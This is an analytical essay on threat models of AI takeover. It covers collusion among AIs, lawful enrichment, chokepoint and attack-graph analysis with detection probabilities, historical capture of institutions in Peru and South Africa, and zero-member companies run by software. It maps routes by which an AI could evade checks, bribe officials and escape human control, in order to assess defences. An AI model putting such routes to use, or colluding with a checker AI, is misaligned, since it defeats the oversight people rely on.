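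Some of the resistance might come from other AIs. A critic of Christiano's scenarios argued on an AI safety forum that organisations will deploy different AIs, years apart and for different purposes, and that each will run only a small part of the world. If an AI chief executive ran a factory in a way that endangered the public, an AI journalist would have reason to report it and an AI policymaker would propose a rule against it. The owners of these AIs would also have their own reasons to stop a rival from growing too strong.

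A large conspiracy is also hard to keep secret. Suppose a plot needs 100 AIs and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. If these chances are independent, the plot stays secret with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With 500 AIs, the probability falls below 1 per cent. But AIs may be much more alike than human conspirators. If all the AIs are copies of one model and always make the same choice, the chance of secrecy is 99 per cent however many there are.

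Commenters replied to the critic that AIs would have reasons to collude. They said that cooperation often works during training, so training may reinforce it, and that even an American advertising AI and a Chinese military AI might each have something the other wants. In a separate discussion, another writer said that AIs strong enough to defeat humanity together could divide everything among themselves and would have little reason to trade with people instead.

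But people might reward an AI that reported such a deal with more than its promised share was worth. Rivalry therefore helps people as long as they can reward informers and punish plotters, but it helps much less once they have lost control of the media and government. One commenter argued that AIs would then settle matters such as the factory's pollution by negotiating with each other, and that human opinion would count only if some of the AIs cared about it.

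The critic put the chance that Christiano's scenarios would lead to an existential catastrophe below 0.1 per cent, but became less confident after reading the replies. One commenter put the chance of extinction at about 90 per cent. Neither estimate is based on data, and they differ largely because the two made different assumptions about how powerful the AIs would be.

### Getting rich within the law

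A contributor to several of these discussions argues that an AI could pursue its own goals through trade, without wasting resources on fighting. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, could take a job and spend its wages on them, and its employer would get useful work without sharing its interest in paperclips. Even if AIs came to own almost everything this way, people might still live comfortably on investments, pensions and welfare payments, as many retired people do now.

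Another participant doubted that the AIs would get so rich, because people could train competing AIs to work for them. The contributor, who did expect AIs to get that rich, objected to calling it a catastrophe if they owned 99.99 per cent of the universe and every human was many times richer than today. Someone else replied that almost everything they cared about depended on what happened to that 99.99 per cent.

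Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep considerable wealth but lose their share of economic influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows that people could be numerous and prosperous yet permanently lose influence over the direction of civilisation. It counts the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to reverse it.

By this standard, people who owned only one ten-thousandth of everything would still be deciding how their societies work if they could vote to tax AIs or change company law. They would lose that ability if AIs could defeat every such vote by spending money on politics, even if people still received generous pensions. Greater inequality of wealth would make this easier, so a peaceful start would not guarantee that people stayed in control.

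People's comfort would depend on their property rights, and the contributor gives two reasons AIs would respect those rights. First, AIs need predictable laws to make long-term plans, and robbing people would make the law less predictable for everyone. Second, AIs become obsolete as better ones appear, so they may not want a rule that lets the strong rob those who can no longer compete. Similarly, societies do not usually seize old people's savings, even though old people could not physically stop them.

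These are better reasons to expect the rule of law to survive than to expect it to protect people. Old people have votes and relatives, and young people expect to be old one day, but no AI expects to become human. AIs could agree to respect the property of obsolete AIs and still exclude people, much as past legal systems protected only some groups' property. A participant in the discussion thought that AIs might eventually gain more by mining cities for raw materials than by employing the people who lived there. Property rights last only if courts and police enforce them. If AIs did that work, people would be relying on AIs to rule against other AIs.

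People could also lose out even if all their property rights were respected. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If a pension doubled while the price of food rose fourfold, it would buy half as much food. Owners of land or of shares in AI companies would gain from the same boom, but people with neither would depend on the state.

### Where the predictions differ

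Much of the present evidence fits both views. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, whose jobs recently seemed vulnerable to automation. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this. But Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete, so rising wages don't count against their argument. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's and say they don't know what comes after it. The two sides may therefore agree about the next few years while disagreeing about the long-term outcome.

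They differ more clearly about control inside organisations. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of income, the share of major corporate decisions that AIs make, and how much AIs spend without supervision. They expect labour's share to fall, and firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind their competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's jobs to shift towards controlling AI. If they are right, we should see supervisors continue to reject some of the AI's proposals. Counting the decisions that AIs make can't settle this, because a manager may delegate many decisions and still be able to take them back. Testing whether an organisation could run without its AI for a month would be more informative.

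Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their case that institutions would resist an AI would be weaker if it did either. But even an AI that did neither could find plenty of helpers, because a courier who accepts a fair wage is not acting against his own interests.

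Researchers could test the argument about rival AIs on a small scale. If rivalry protects people, an AI that checks another's work would report serious misconduct even when both stand to gain by hiding it. If AIs tend to collude, the checker would sometimes cover for the other, perhaps most often when the two are copies of one model. The idea that AIs would rather grow rich lawfully implies that an AI with a good legal way to reach its goal will usually not use an illegal one. The hardest test of that idea is when the AI is confident that nobody would find out.

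Real failures would also provide evidence. Suppose an AI with authority over a company's spending causes a large loss. If institutions resist, the company, its insurers or its regulator will reduce the AI's authority and keep it reduced. If they absorb AI, the company will restore that authority within months because its competitors' AIs never lost theirs.

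## Whether chokepoint reasoning carries over from misuse to takeover

The case for guarding chokepoints comes from misuse, in which a person wants an AI's help to kill a large number of people. Weapons that could do this require scarce materials or skills that few people have. The person may have money and many possible plans, but nearly all of the plans depend on these same few things. If defenders guard the materials and stop AI systems from teaching the skills, most plans fail, including those no defender has thought of.

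Similar reasoning can apply to an AI that acts on its own. In Scientific American in 2025, Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND listed four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems such as nuclear launch systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep going after people were gone. His team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

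Two of these requirements disappear if the AI only needs lasting power. It doesn't have to control missiles, and it can rely on people to run the power stations. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* also points out that control could come before weapons. An AI that already ruled people could order a few of them to make weapons, perhaps giving them a false reason, and could take its time. Guards on dangerous materials would not help much if they took orders from the AI. But the reply covers only what happens after the AI has gained control, so it doesn't show whether there are chokepoints on the way there.

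### Plans as paths through a graph

Computer security has exact definitions for this problem. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002), represent a break-in as a graph. Each point is a state of the network, and each arrow is a step that takes the intruder from one state to another. A plan is a path π from the starting state to a state in which the intruder has succeeded, and L(π) is the set of steps on that path. A set of steps C is a cut set (Jha and colleagues call it a critical set) if

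C ∩ L(π) ≠ ∅ for every successful path π.

Every successful plan uses at least one step in C, so removing all the steps in C stops the intruder. A chokepoint is a single step that forms a cut set by itself. Reliability engineers use "cut set" differently. *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems* (Vatn, 2011) uses it to mean a group of failures that together guarantee an accident.

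Suppose an AI can get a company by registering or buying one, and either way needs a bank account to pay its staff. Registering and buying together form a cut set, and opening the account is a chokepoint. If the staff would accept cryptocurrency, the account is no longer a chokepoint.

Jha and colleagues analyze a small network in which an intruder has four kinds of attack. Three of them are essential. Without the fourth, the intruder can still succeed but will set off an alarm. Blocking a step can therefore help even when the step has a substitute, if the substitute is easier to detect. For example, an AI that couldn't use an anonymous company might have to use one whose owners are on a public register.

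The method finds every attack in the model, but it can't find one that depends on a step the analyst left out. Graphs also grow quickly. When Jha and colleagues added two computers, four kinds of attack and some other details, their graph had 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows. They show that finding the smallest cut set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large graph, but they offer a good approximate one. Nobody could draw a complete graph of the ways to gain influence in an economy, so anyone who claims that a step is a chokepoint there has to argue that every plan would need it, just as every computer needs electricity.

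### Many routes and long routes

Mantel and Probst (2019) describe attack trees, a notation that distinguishes subgoals an attacker must all achieve from alternatives where any one is enough. More alternatives help the attacker, while more required steps help the defender. The two examples below use only invented inputs to illustrate how large these effects can be.

Suppose an AI has n routes to influence, and defenders have an independent 95 per cent chance of blocking each one. The chance that at least one route stays open is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5 per cent for one route, 23 per cent for five and 64 per cent for twenty. Defences that look strong individually would therefore probably fail against an AI with twenty routes. If all twenty routes passed through one chokepoint, and defenders had a 95 per cent chance of blocking it, the chance of an opening would be 5 per cent.

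Now suppose a single route has 20 steps, defenders have an independent 10 per cent chance of detecting each step, and detection ends the attempt. The AI gets through undetected with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so even weak checks can stop most attempts at a long plan. But if the AI makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one goes undetected is 1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)¹⁰, or about 73 per cent.

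These results change if the defences share a weakness. In the first example, if the same identity-checking software guards all twenty routes and one flaw defeats it everywhere, the chance of an opening falls back to 5 per cent, but any opening exposes every route. Shared weaknesses are worse when defenders put several checks on the same route. Two independent checks that each miss 5 per cent of cases together miss only 0.25 per cent, but if they miss the same cases, the second check is useless. Schematex's software documentation gives the example of a backup pump that shares a power supply with the main pump. In the 20-step plan, if every check looks for the same sign and the AI either always shows it or never does, the AI goes undetected 90 per cent of the time.

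The AI's chance of success also depends on what people do after they detect an attempt. If it makes its ten attempts at the same time and people shut it down when they discover any of them, all ten must go undetected, which has a chance of less than one in a billion. If it makes them one after another and the first discovery ends the series, its chance is 12 per cent however many attempts it had planned. If each discovery has an even chance of ending the series, its chance is about 22 per cent even with unlimited attempts.

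A bank that closes an account because of odd paperwork may never learn that an AI opened it, so the AI can try another bank. In these examples, connecting discoveries helps more than slightly improving each check. Raising the chance of detection at each step from 10 to 11 per cent only lowers the AI's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts from 73 to 64 per cent. Banks, registrars and AI developers might therefore gain a lot by sharing what they find, provided they can tell when separate suspicious cases involve the same AI.

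### Lawful steps with many substitutes

A check can detect a step only if something is wrong with that step. A bank clerk who examines a courier's wages may find nothing wrong, even if the courier works for a misaligned AI. In the network that Jha and colleagues analyze, one of the intruder's indispensable steps is a remote login, which users normally have legitimate reasons to make. An administrator could disable that kind of login and annoy some users, but a government could not stop hiring, advertising or political argument without banning commerce and speech. Weapons materials are much easier to restrict because few people have a legitimate use for them.

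Most of these steps also have substitutes. If one freelancer refuses a job, another may accept it. Every version of the institutional route includes persuading somebody to help, and Vermeer lists this among his requirements, but there are billions of people to try. Jha and colleagues count the same attack on two computers as two steps. By that count, persuading one courier and persuading another are also separate steps. A kind of action that every plan includes is a useful chokepoint for defenders only if they have a measure that covers all, or nearly all, of the ways to do it.

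The AI might also get the rules changed. A commenter on Carlsmith's post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* imagined AIs that persuade politicians to legalise the heat pollution from self-replicating factories, which then spread across the ocean floor and boil the oceans. The commenter called the example extreme, and a government would presumably change its mind before the oceans boiled. But political influence is one of the five routes, so an AI might target any defence that is only a legal rule. Lobbying could also weaken the rules on weapons materials, but it couldn't make the materials easy to produce.

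### Steps that every route might share

Some trades with many substitutes still depend on a few businesses, as spam email did in 2011. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis, Enright and colleagues, 2011) traced how spammers made money by analyzing three months of spam and making more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the medicines, replica goods and software on offer. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) adds that the banks were in Azerbaijan, St Kitts and Nevis, and Latvia, and that, because of the cost, spammers rarely switched banks.

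The researchers concluded that stopping payments would work better than shutting down web servers, which Scientific American's *Secret to Stopping Spam* called "hydralike". According to Discover's *How to Stop Spammers*, they suggested that Visa and Mastercard refuse to settle payments to known spammers' accounts. This could cover many banks at once, and card companies already blocked some online gambling payments. Discover notes that the measure would also raise questions about civil liberties.

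This is good evidence that an industry can have a bottleneck that isn't obvious from outside. But the 95 per cent figure covers which banks spammers used when they were free to choose, not what they would have done if those banks had refused them. Virus Bulletin warned that spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before, and that a lot of spam doesn't sell anything directly. An AI with an honest software business would also have far more banks to choose from than someone selling replica watches, because ordinary banks would want it as a customer.

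Computing power is the strongest candidate for a chokepoint on the institutional route, since an AI has to run on something. How easily an AI can find substitute hardware depends partly on its size. A model that needs a data centre has few places to hide, compared with millions for one that runs on a desktop computer. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies rent servers for the AIs. But an AI doesn't need to hide if its owner is happy to keep it running, so control of computing power protects people only if those who have that control are willing to use it.

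Accounts in the name of a person or a legal entity are a weaker candidate for a chokepoint. An AI that handles a lot of money will usually need somebody to hold an account for it, and a bank can ask who that is. Ways around this include a friend who lends his name, a hired director, cryptocurrency, and the ordinary business account of a company that already uses the AI. Auditors have measured how often real checks miss some of these arrangements. Even perfect checks wouldn't stop an AI that gains influence only by talking to people, because it doesn't need an account.

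The AI may also need courts and police to enforce its claims. A company's wealth consists largely of property and contracts, and a company can't lawfully evict a tenant or seize a debtor's goods by itself. If the state refused to enforce an AI's claims, the AI could lose what it had gained over many years. This check is especially valuable because it is still available after the earlier ones have failed. To get around it, the AI could move assets to a friendlier country, rely on staff who are loyal without a contract, or use force, which would be hard to mistake for normal business.

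However, a court would first have to find out which claims belonged to the AI. It might also hesitate to cancel the contracts of a company with thousands of innocent employees and creditors. An AI with political influence would have a strong reason to use it on the officials who make these decisions.

None of these steps is clearly a chokepoint, but guarding all of them would block many more plans than guarding one. A company that runs its AI on approved servers still needs bank accounts and courts, and an AI that spreads its ideas without money still needs computers. The hardest case to guard against is probably an AI that builds a political movement with its owner's approval and the help of unpaid volunteers. It might not need a bank account or a court until its followers had won an election, and by then they would have some control over the police.

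### An AI with only a few routes

An AI that isn't capable enough to use every route may be easier to stop. When one method is blocked, a more capable AI may find a similar one that isn't, a problem Carlsmith calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor" in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. For example, an AI trained not to lie may get the same result through misleading statements that it doesn't count as lies. If an AI has only a few methods available, even imprecise training against them might be enough to stop it.

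A commenter who had modelled the incentives of such AIs replied that the model left out how likely people were to block the remaining routes. The commenter was pessimistic about steering an AI towards harmless plans, expecting that an AI under that kind of pressure would look for plans that seem harmless but gradually improve its position.

This is a serious worry for the institutional route. Defenders will probably block hacking and obvious fraud first, because those are easiest to recognise. An AI of limited ability would then be left with earning money, giving advice and making itself useful, which nobody would want to block. But these methods are slow, which gives people more time to examine or replace the AI.

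Ordinary institutions already deal with people whose aims differ from their employers', mostly without chokepoints. Carlsmith's 2021 report gives the example of a contractor named Bob, who wants money for himself. His client pays him for his work, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and relies on the law to make stealing unattractive. Bob could still find a way to steal, but working is a better option for him. Carlsmith adds that this depends on Bob's abilities, since a skilled hacker might get into the account or escape detection. The same precautions could restrain an AI that expects to be caught, but they would become less effective as it got better at escaping detection.

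### Strengthening defences in many places

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers many separate defences to a few central ones. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticises a scenario in which a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in this scenario while everybody else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could install air filters and disease sensors in people's buildings.

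Buterin argues that the defences only have to make an attack likely to fail at least partly, because an AI that already has a powerful position would have a lot to lose by attacking. In Carlsmith's example of the employee who considers stealing, this is like lowering the chance of success (p) when the value of carrying on as normal (N) is already high. The argument applies much less well to the institutional route, because an AI whose lobbying fails can usually keep its business and try again next year.

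His defences against weapons also depend on institutions. He says they can work only if Consensus-1 doesn't control everyone who runs physical security, can't hack every region's defences at once, and hasn't persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves. If an AI had captured governments and public opinion, the first and third conditions would already have failed.

Buterin recommends defending against persuasion with a less centralised internet and an AI for each person that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Someone facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly less capable than the persuader. He thinks it would be hard to get everyone to use such tools quickly, but more realistic to give them to politicians, civil servants and key company staff. He expects defenders to win eventually in software, because developers with good AI tools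 could find the flaws in their code before releasing it, but there is no similar way to find every argument that might mislead a civil servant.

Buterin summarises his approach as "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central system of defence and use it for attack. This is a real disadvantage of chokepoints. If every payment in a country needed approval from one office, an AI that captured the office could approve its own payments and block its opponents'. Spreading the checks among many banks avoids this, but it also gives the AI many banks to try, and one careless bank may be enough. Buterin doesn't reject central controls altogether, and supports a treaty to regulate the most advanced computing hardware, which he insists should not exempt the military.

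Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) that armour isn't always feasible. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, he points out, not by giving everyone body armour. He also doubted that the loyal AIs would exist, since in the scenario's bad ending nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, added that AIs would be the ones developing the defensive technology. If all the best AIs were allied, they could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or make a poor version of it.

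Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots, if defences are supposed to keep ahead of threats. The example suggests that even when a defence can be built, somebody still has to pay for it before the harm is obvious and get it to the people who need it.

Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, suggested that a developer could test whether its AI was holding back by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and separately asking human experts for 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence against it. Kokotajlo answered that outside experts could already list good measures OpenAI hasn't taken to limit its own power, and that people disagree about what to conclude about its motives. Lukas Finnveden replied that a company's staff would have much more leverage over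 their AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed, provided the whole company distrusted the AI, but he expected the company's leaders to trust it and only a few junior employees to be suspicious.

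## Historical cases of institutions captured by money and influence

People have often gained control of institutions by paying the officials who ran them, and a few of these cases were recorded well enough to show which safeguards failed. The most detailed records come from Peru in the 1990s. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels. He demanded receipts, had some of the people he paid sign contracts, and filmed many of the meetings.

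### What Montesinos paid in Peru

McMillan and Zoido, in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), used these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori re-elected for a third term. The figures for judges are the least certain, because many of the payments to them are missing from the records.

| Who he paid | Usual monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total | How many he needed |
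|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | $250,000 (all judges) | A majority of the Supreme Court, and friendly judges in sensitive cases |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten more members of Congress |
| Main television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

The last column explains much of the difference in price. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed ten of the 69 opposition members for a majority. He paid twelve to change parties and five others to stay and inform on their colleagues. Because he had two more defectors than he needed and could easily replace anyone who asked too much, no single member could hold out for more. But a television channel that refused could damage him by itself, however many others he had bought.

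McMillan and Zoido also think television mattered more. They write V(M, J) for the value of control to Montesinos, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J does the same for the judges. Their claim is that

V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0.

Montesinos's control of the judges would have been useless to him without control of the media. Media control helped him even without the judges, because honest judges and politicians can do little about a corrupt government if the public never hears them. When an opposition candidate held a press conference that no major channel covered, Montesinos remarked that the event had never existed.

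The sizes of the bribes are imperfect evidence for this. Channel owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them. The bribes also reflect only how much Montesinos thought each check on his power mattered, and he could be wrong. For example, he left one small cable station, Channel N, unbought, partly because it had only tens of thousands of subscribers.

Still, the case suggests that many independent news outlets can provide a defence even without a chokepoint. Although an AI with twenty routes to influence needs only one to stay open, keeping a secret from the public requires every major outlet to stay quiet. Suppose each of Peru's seven private channels had an independent 80 per cent chance of selling its news coverage (an invented figure). The chance that all seven would sell is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. The protection is weaker if the outlets share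 a weakness, and several of Peru's were deep in debt.

No court would have enforced these bargains, so Montesinos needed other ways to hold people to them. He usually paid monthly, which gave people a reason to stay loyal, and he could use his films to ruin anyone who turned on him. An AI that relied on secret payments wouldn't need a state to uphold its contracts either, which weakens the defence of refusing to uphold them.

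### The force behind the bribes

Money was only one source of Montesinos's power. His agents tapped the telephones of enemies and allies, and screens in his office showed live pictures from hidden cameras in the presidential palace, Congress and the courts. He controlled promotions in the armed forces, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 top posts. Thirteen of them had been his classmates at the military academy.

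The state also supplied much of the bribe money. Congress did not supervise the intelligence budget, which grew more than fiftyfold in ten years, and other government agencies passed him unrecorded cash.

Force had weakened some of these institutions before Montesinos paid anyone in them. In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution, which helped him gain control of the judges. By 1997 nearly three-quarters of judges held provisional posts, so the government could dismiss them. Montesinos also ran death squads, but they mostly targeted peasants and students. He thought violence against prominent people was not worth the consequences.

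He had other ways to deal with prominent people. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of the second-largest channel, said he turned down $19 million for control of its news. In 1997, after the channel reported on torture by the intelligence service, the government took away Ivcher's citizenship. The law barred foreigners from owning a channel, and a friendly judge gave control of Ivcher's channel to shareholders who supported the government.

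An outsider with the same money but no power to dismiss judges or revoke someone's citizenship would probably have bought less influence. Peru is therefore good evidence that bribery can severely weaken a democracy when the briber already controls part of the state, but much weaker evidence that money alone could do this.

### How the arrangement ended

In September 2000 opposition politicians obtained a film of Montesinos paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the film from his office. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and activists set up large screens in the streets for people who didn't subscribe. Montesinos threatened the owners of the other channels, but they began to show it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

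McMillan and Zoido argue that television had its effect by helping people coordinate. Protesting alone is dangerous and useless, so people protest when they expect many others to join them. Viewers of a broadcast learn about the crime and also know that everyone else has heard about it.

But exposure doesn't always bring a leader down. In the same year, a Ukrainian politician released recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma ordered officials to harass opponents and manipulate voting. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma stayed in power. In Peru, by contrast, growth had slowed and a blatantly rigged election had already brought people onto the streets. The Peruvian evidence was also on film, which is harder to deny than a newspaper report. Film might be less convincing now that an accused official can say an AI made it.

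### State capture in South Africa

The Guptas, a family of businessmen close to President Jacob Zuma, held no public office and had no army, so they are a closer parallel to an AI that acts through companies. The Zondo Commission, a judicial inquiry, spent four years on the case. The commission concluded that state capture had taken place and that pliable officials had overseen the improper award of contracts, according to Engineering News' *Graft probe makes damning findings against top officials*. Zuma has repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

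In South Africa, control over appointments came before much of the money. Zuma insisted in 2009 that Siyabonga Gama run Transnet, the state freight company, although the board preferred someone else and Gama had been found unsuitable, according to TimesLIVE's *Zondo report unveils a hornets’ nest of corruption and racketeering* (2022). The Zondo Commission wanted prosecutors to consider charges against most of the board that took over Eskom, the state electricity company, in December 2014. It wanted the same for the minister involved in appointing that board, according to Corruption Watch's *Zondo commission final report* (2022).

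An official who owes his post to an outsider can sign contracts that look ordinary. *SOE contracts with Guptas' New Age newspaper were unlawful* (Bezuidenhout, 2022) reports that Transnet, Eskom and South African Airways made unlawful deals worth millions of rand with the Guptas' newspaper, *The New Age*. The companies' managers broke the rules, but a bank would not be surprised to see a large company paying a newspaper for its services.

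A contractor can also pay the people who are supposed to supervise it. Vincent Smith chaired the parliamentary committee on prisons while taking money from Bosasa, a company with prison contracts. Daily Maverick's *From Parliament to prison* (2026) reports that a former Bosasa executive put the payments at more than R800,000, and that the company received at least R2.37 billion in government contracts between 2000 and 2016. Smith had not told Parliament that he was the sole owner and director of a company involved in the fraud.

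Some officials helped expose the scheme by refusing to cooperate. Mcebisi Jonas, a deputy finance minister, said someone had tried to bribe him to become finance minister and serve the Guptas, and the Commission believed him. The Economist's *The rot that spread* credits this case with setting off the investigations. The article also reports the Commission's finding that Zuma had discouraged the intelligence service from looking into early concerns about the family.

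The Public Protector, who handles complaints about the government, could still investigate the Guptas. PARI's *The Zondo Commission* (2022) describes how the Public Protector reported on them in October 2016 and called for an inquiry under a judge chosen by the Chief Justice rather than by Zuma. Zuma went to court to stop the inquiry, lost in December 2017, and had to announce it himself a few weeks later. Banks had meanwhile closed the Guptas' accounts, an episode that the inquiry's last report covers and the Financial and Fiscal Commission (2022) summarises.

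South Africa has reversed only part of the damage. Daily Maverick's *Lessons from Zondo teach the Madlanga Commission to catch corrupt cops* (2026) counts more than R16 billion in recovered assets and unpaid taxes, but only three significant convictions by July 2026 that came directly from the Zondo Commission's evidence. One of those convicted was an engineer who had lied about his qualifications. In a separate case, a court has convicted two directors and three Gupta-linked companies of fraud and money laundering but has postponed their sentencing (Patel, 2026, *Gupta-linked R107m convicts must wait until 2027 for sentencing*).

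The largest case concerns Transnet's purchase of 1,064 locomotives, part of a programme worth more than R54 billion. Prosecutors first brought it to court in 2022. In November 2026 a judge refused to strike the case off because of delays, but the trial had still not begun (Mail & Guardian, *Molefe, Singh lose bid to have multibillion-rand Transnet corruption case struck off*, 2026). South Africa also failed to extradite two Gupta brothers from the United Arab Emirates (Dolley, *SA’s Gupta extradition flop now dulls UAE’s shiny approach*, 2026).

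The institutions meant to prevent a repeat are also incomplete. In August 2026, South Africa still lacked the independent procurement watchdog that the Commission had recommended (Grange, *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report*, 2026). The state's main anti-corruption unit itself came under investigation. Its head resigned and several officials were suspended, according to Daily Maverick's *‘No one is immune’* (2026).

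The capture ended in both countries, but the people responsible kept their influence for years after the first warnings. An AI might use that much time to make itself harder to remove.

### Why political donations buy less than expected

Companies should spend far more on politics than they do if influence is as cheap everywhere as bribing judges was in Peru. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) found it still unsolved in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* American defence firms and people associated with them gave about $13 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. If donations bought contracts, firms should have given more. Yet 40 per cent of the 500 largest companies had no political action committee, the kind of fund companies could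 legally use to donate to federal candidates, and few committees gave as much as the law allowed.

One explanation is that donations don't change many votes. Ansolabehere and his co-authors reviewed nearly 40 articles on donations and votes in Congress. In about three out of four tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction.

These tests are difficult because donors prefer politicians who already agree with them. A business group may give money to a member who would have voted its way for nothing. To deal with this, the three researchers compared members of the House of Representatives with themselves in different years between 1978 and 1994. In simplified form, their model is

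score = a + y + bC + cL + error.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how often a member voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The term *a* is the member's own usual score, *y* is a shift shared by all members that year, and *C* and *L* are donations from companies and unions. Without a separate *a* for each member, an extra $60,000 from companies was associated with a rise of up to 2 points, while a change of party was associated with a difference of more than 30 points. Including *a* reduced the rise from company donations to about a tenth of a point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

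Other researchers have found that donations change votes. Thomas Stratmann estimated that a $3,000 donation from the sugar industry made a vote for sugar subsidies almost certain in 1985. The subsidy won by 267 votes to 146, and he estimated that it would have lost by 203 to 210 without the industry's money. The industry gave about $192,000 and kept a benefit worth roughly $1 billion a year. Stratmann's 2002 study of banking votes also found that donations mattered, even when it compared each member's votes over time. A 1997 study by Stephen Bronars and John Lott used the same approach and found little effect. Money may therefore matter most on narrow questions that few voters follow, such as a small change in payment rules that an AI might seek.

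The research also focuses on recorded votes, which parties and voters can see. A donor might get more from less visible favors, such as a politician dropping a clause in committee or delaying an inspection. And the data predate the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which allowed companies and unions to spend unlimited sums on their own campaigning.

The American results are consistent with the Peruvian prices. American law lets candidates spend donations on their campaigns but not on themselves, whereas Montesinos gave officials bribes worth several times their salaries, which they could keep. American politicians could also raise most of their money from individuals, so each company had little leverage over them. An AI that stayed within the law would face the same limits unless it could spend far more than any ordinary donor. If it offered bribes, any official it approached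 could report it.

### What carries over to an AI

Montesinos and the Guptas each had a president's protection. Montesinos became indispensable to Fujimori, a newcomer without a party, by linking him to the army, where Montesinos had former classmates among the generals. An AI could become indispensable to an isolated leader by giving good advice, but it would lack those personal ties to the military. The Guptas had family, companies and years of personal acquaintance, and an AI would need people willing to act for it to provide most of these.

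An AI would be better than Montesinos at managing a large network. He dealt with more than 1,600 people and needed films, receipts and a bookkeeper to keep track of them. The bookkeeper and one of the films brought him down. An AI could remember every promise and hold hundreds of conversations at once without an assistant who might betray it. But its developer might keep logs of those conversations, and the logs could be even more complete than Montesinos's films.

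A misaligned AI would also have trouble getting people to trust it. A politician who took a monthly payment from Montesinos could expect him to be there the next month, and knew that exposure would ruin them both. An AI can't go to prison, so it would have less to fear from a scandal than its human partners, who might worry that it would sacrifice them. Its developer might also replace it before the next payment. Prosecutors could still charge the people who helped it, as they did with about 1,600 Peruvians, but this would deter only those who knew they were doing something wrong.

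We can't infer from these cases how often such attempts succeed. Historians know about Peru because a film leaked, and about South Africa because an official refused a bribe and an independent office investigated. The record omits captures that nobody discovered and many failed attempts, such as offers that officials turned down and never mentioned. Legal influence may never have been investigated, and an AI that could choose its methods would have good reason to prefer legal ones.

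## What company law lets software own and do

The Guptas did much of their business through companies. An AI that obeyed the law would need a company even more than they did, because the law treats software as property, and property can't own things. Suppose an AI earns $50,000 from freelance work and a sympathetic user keeps the money in his bank account. Legally the money is his. He can spend it, the AI can't sue him, and his heirs inherit the money if he dies.

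A company removes most of these difficulties, because it can hold the money and employ people in its own name, and it outlives its founder. If the sympathetic user ran the company and spent its money on himself, the company could sue him. But someone still has to make its decisions, and lawyers disagree about whether software could do that with no person above it.

### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law already allows this by accident. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come mostly from a contract called the operating agreement. A person forms an LLC with herself as the only member, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides, and transfers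 the program and some money to the company. Then she resigns. The company now has no members, but the agreement still commits it to the program's decisions.

The obvious obstacle is that, under a model statute many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern answers that this is only a default rule, so the operating agreement can replace it. If a state required a member, two such companies could own each other.

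Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) accepts the argument and treats the result as a danger. LoPucki expected companies under software control to do best in crime and terrorism, because the threat of prison can't deter software. He also thought governments would struggle to stop them. Software could control most kinds of company, not just LLCs, and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. A company can also move its registration between states, and states that earn fees from companies compete to attract them.

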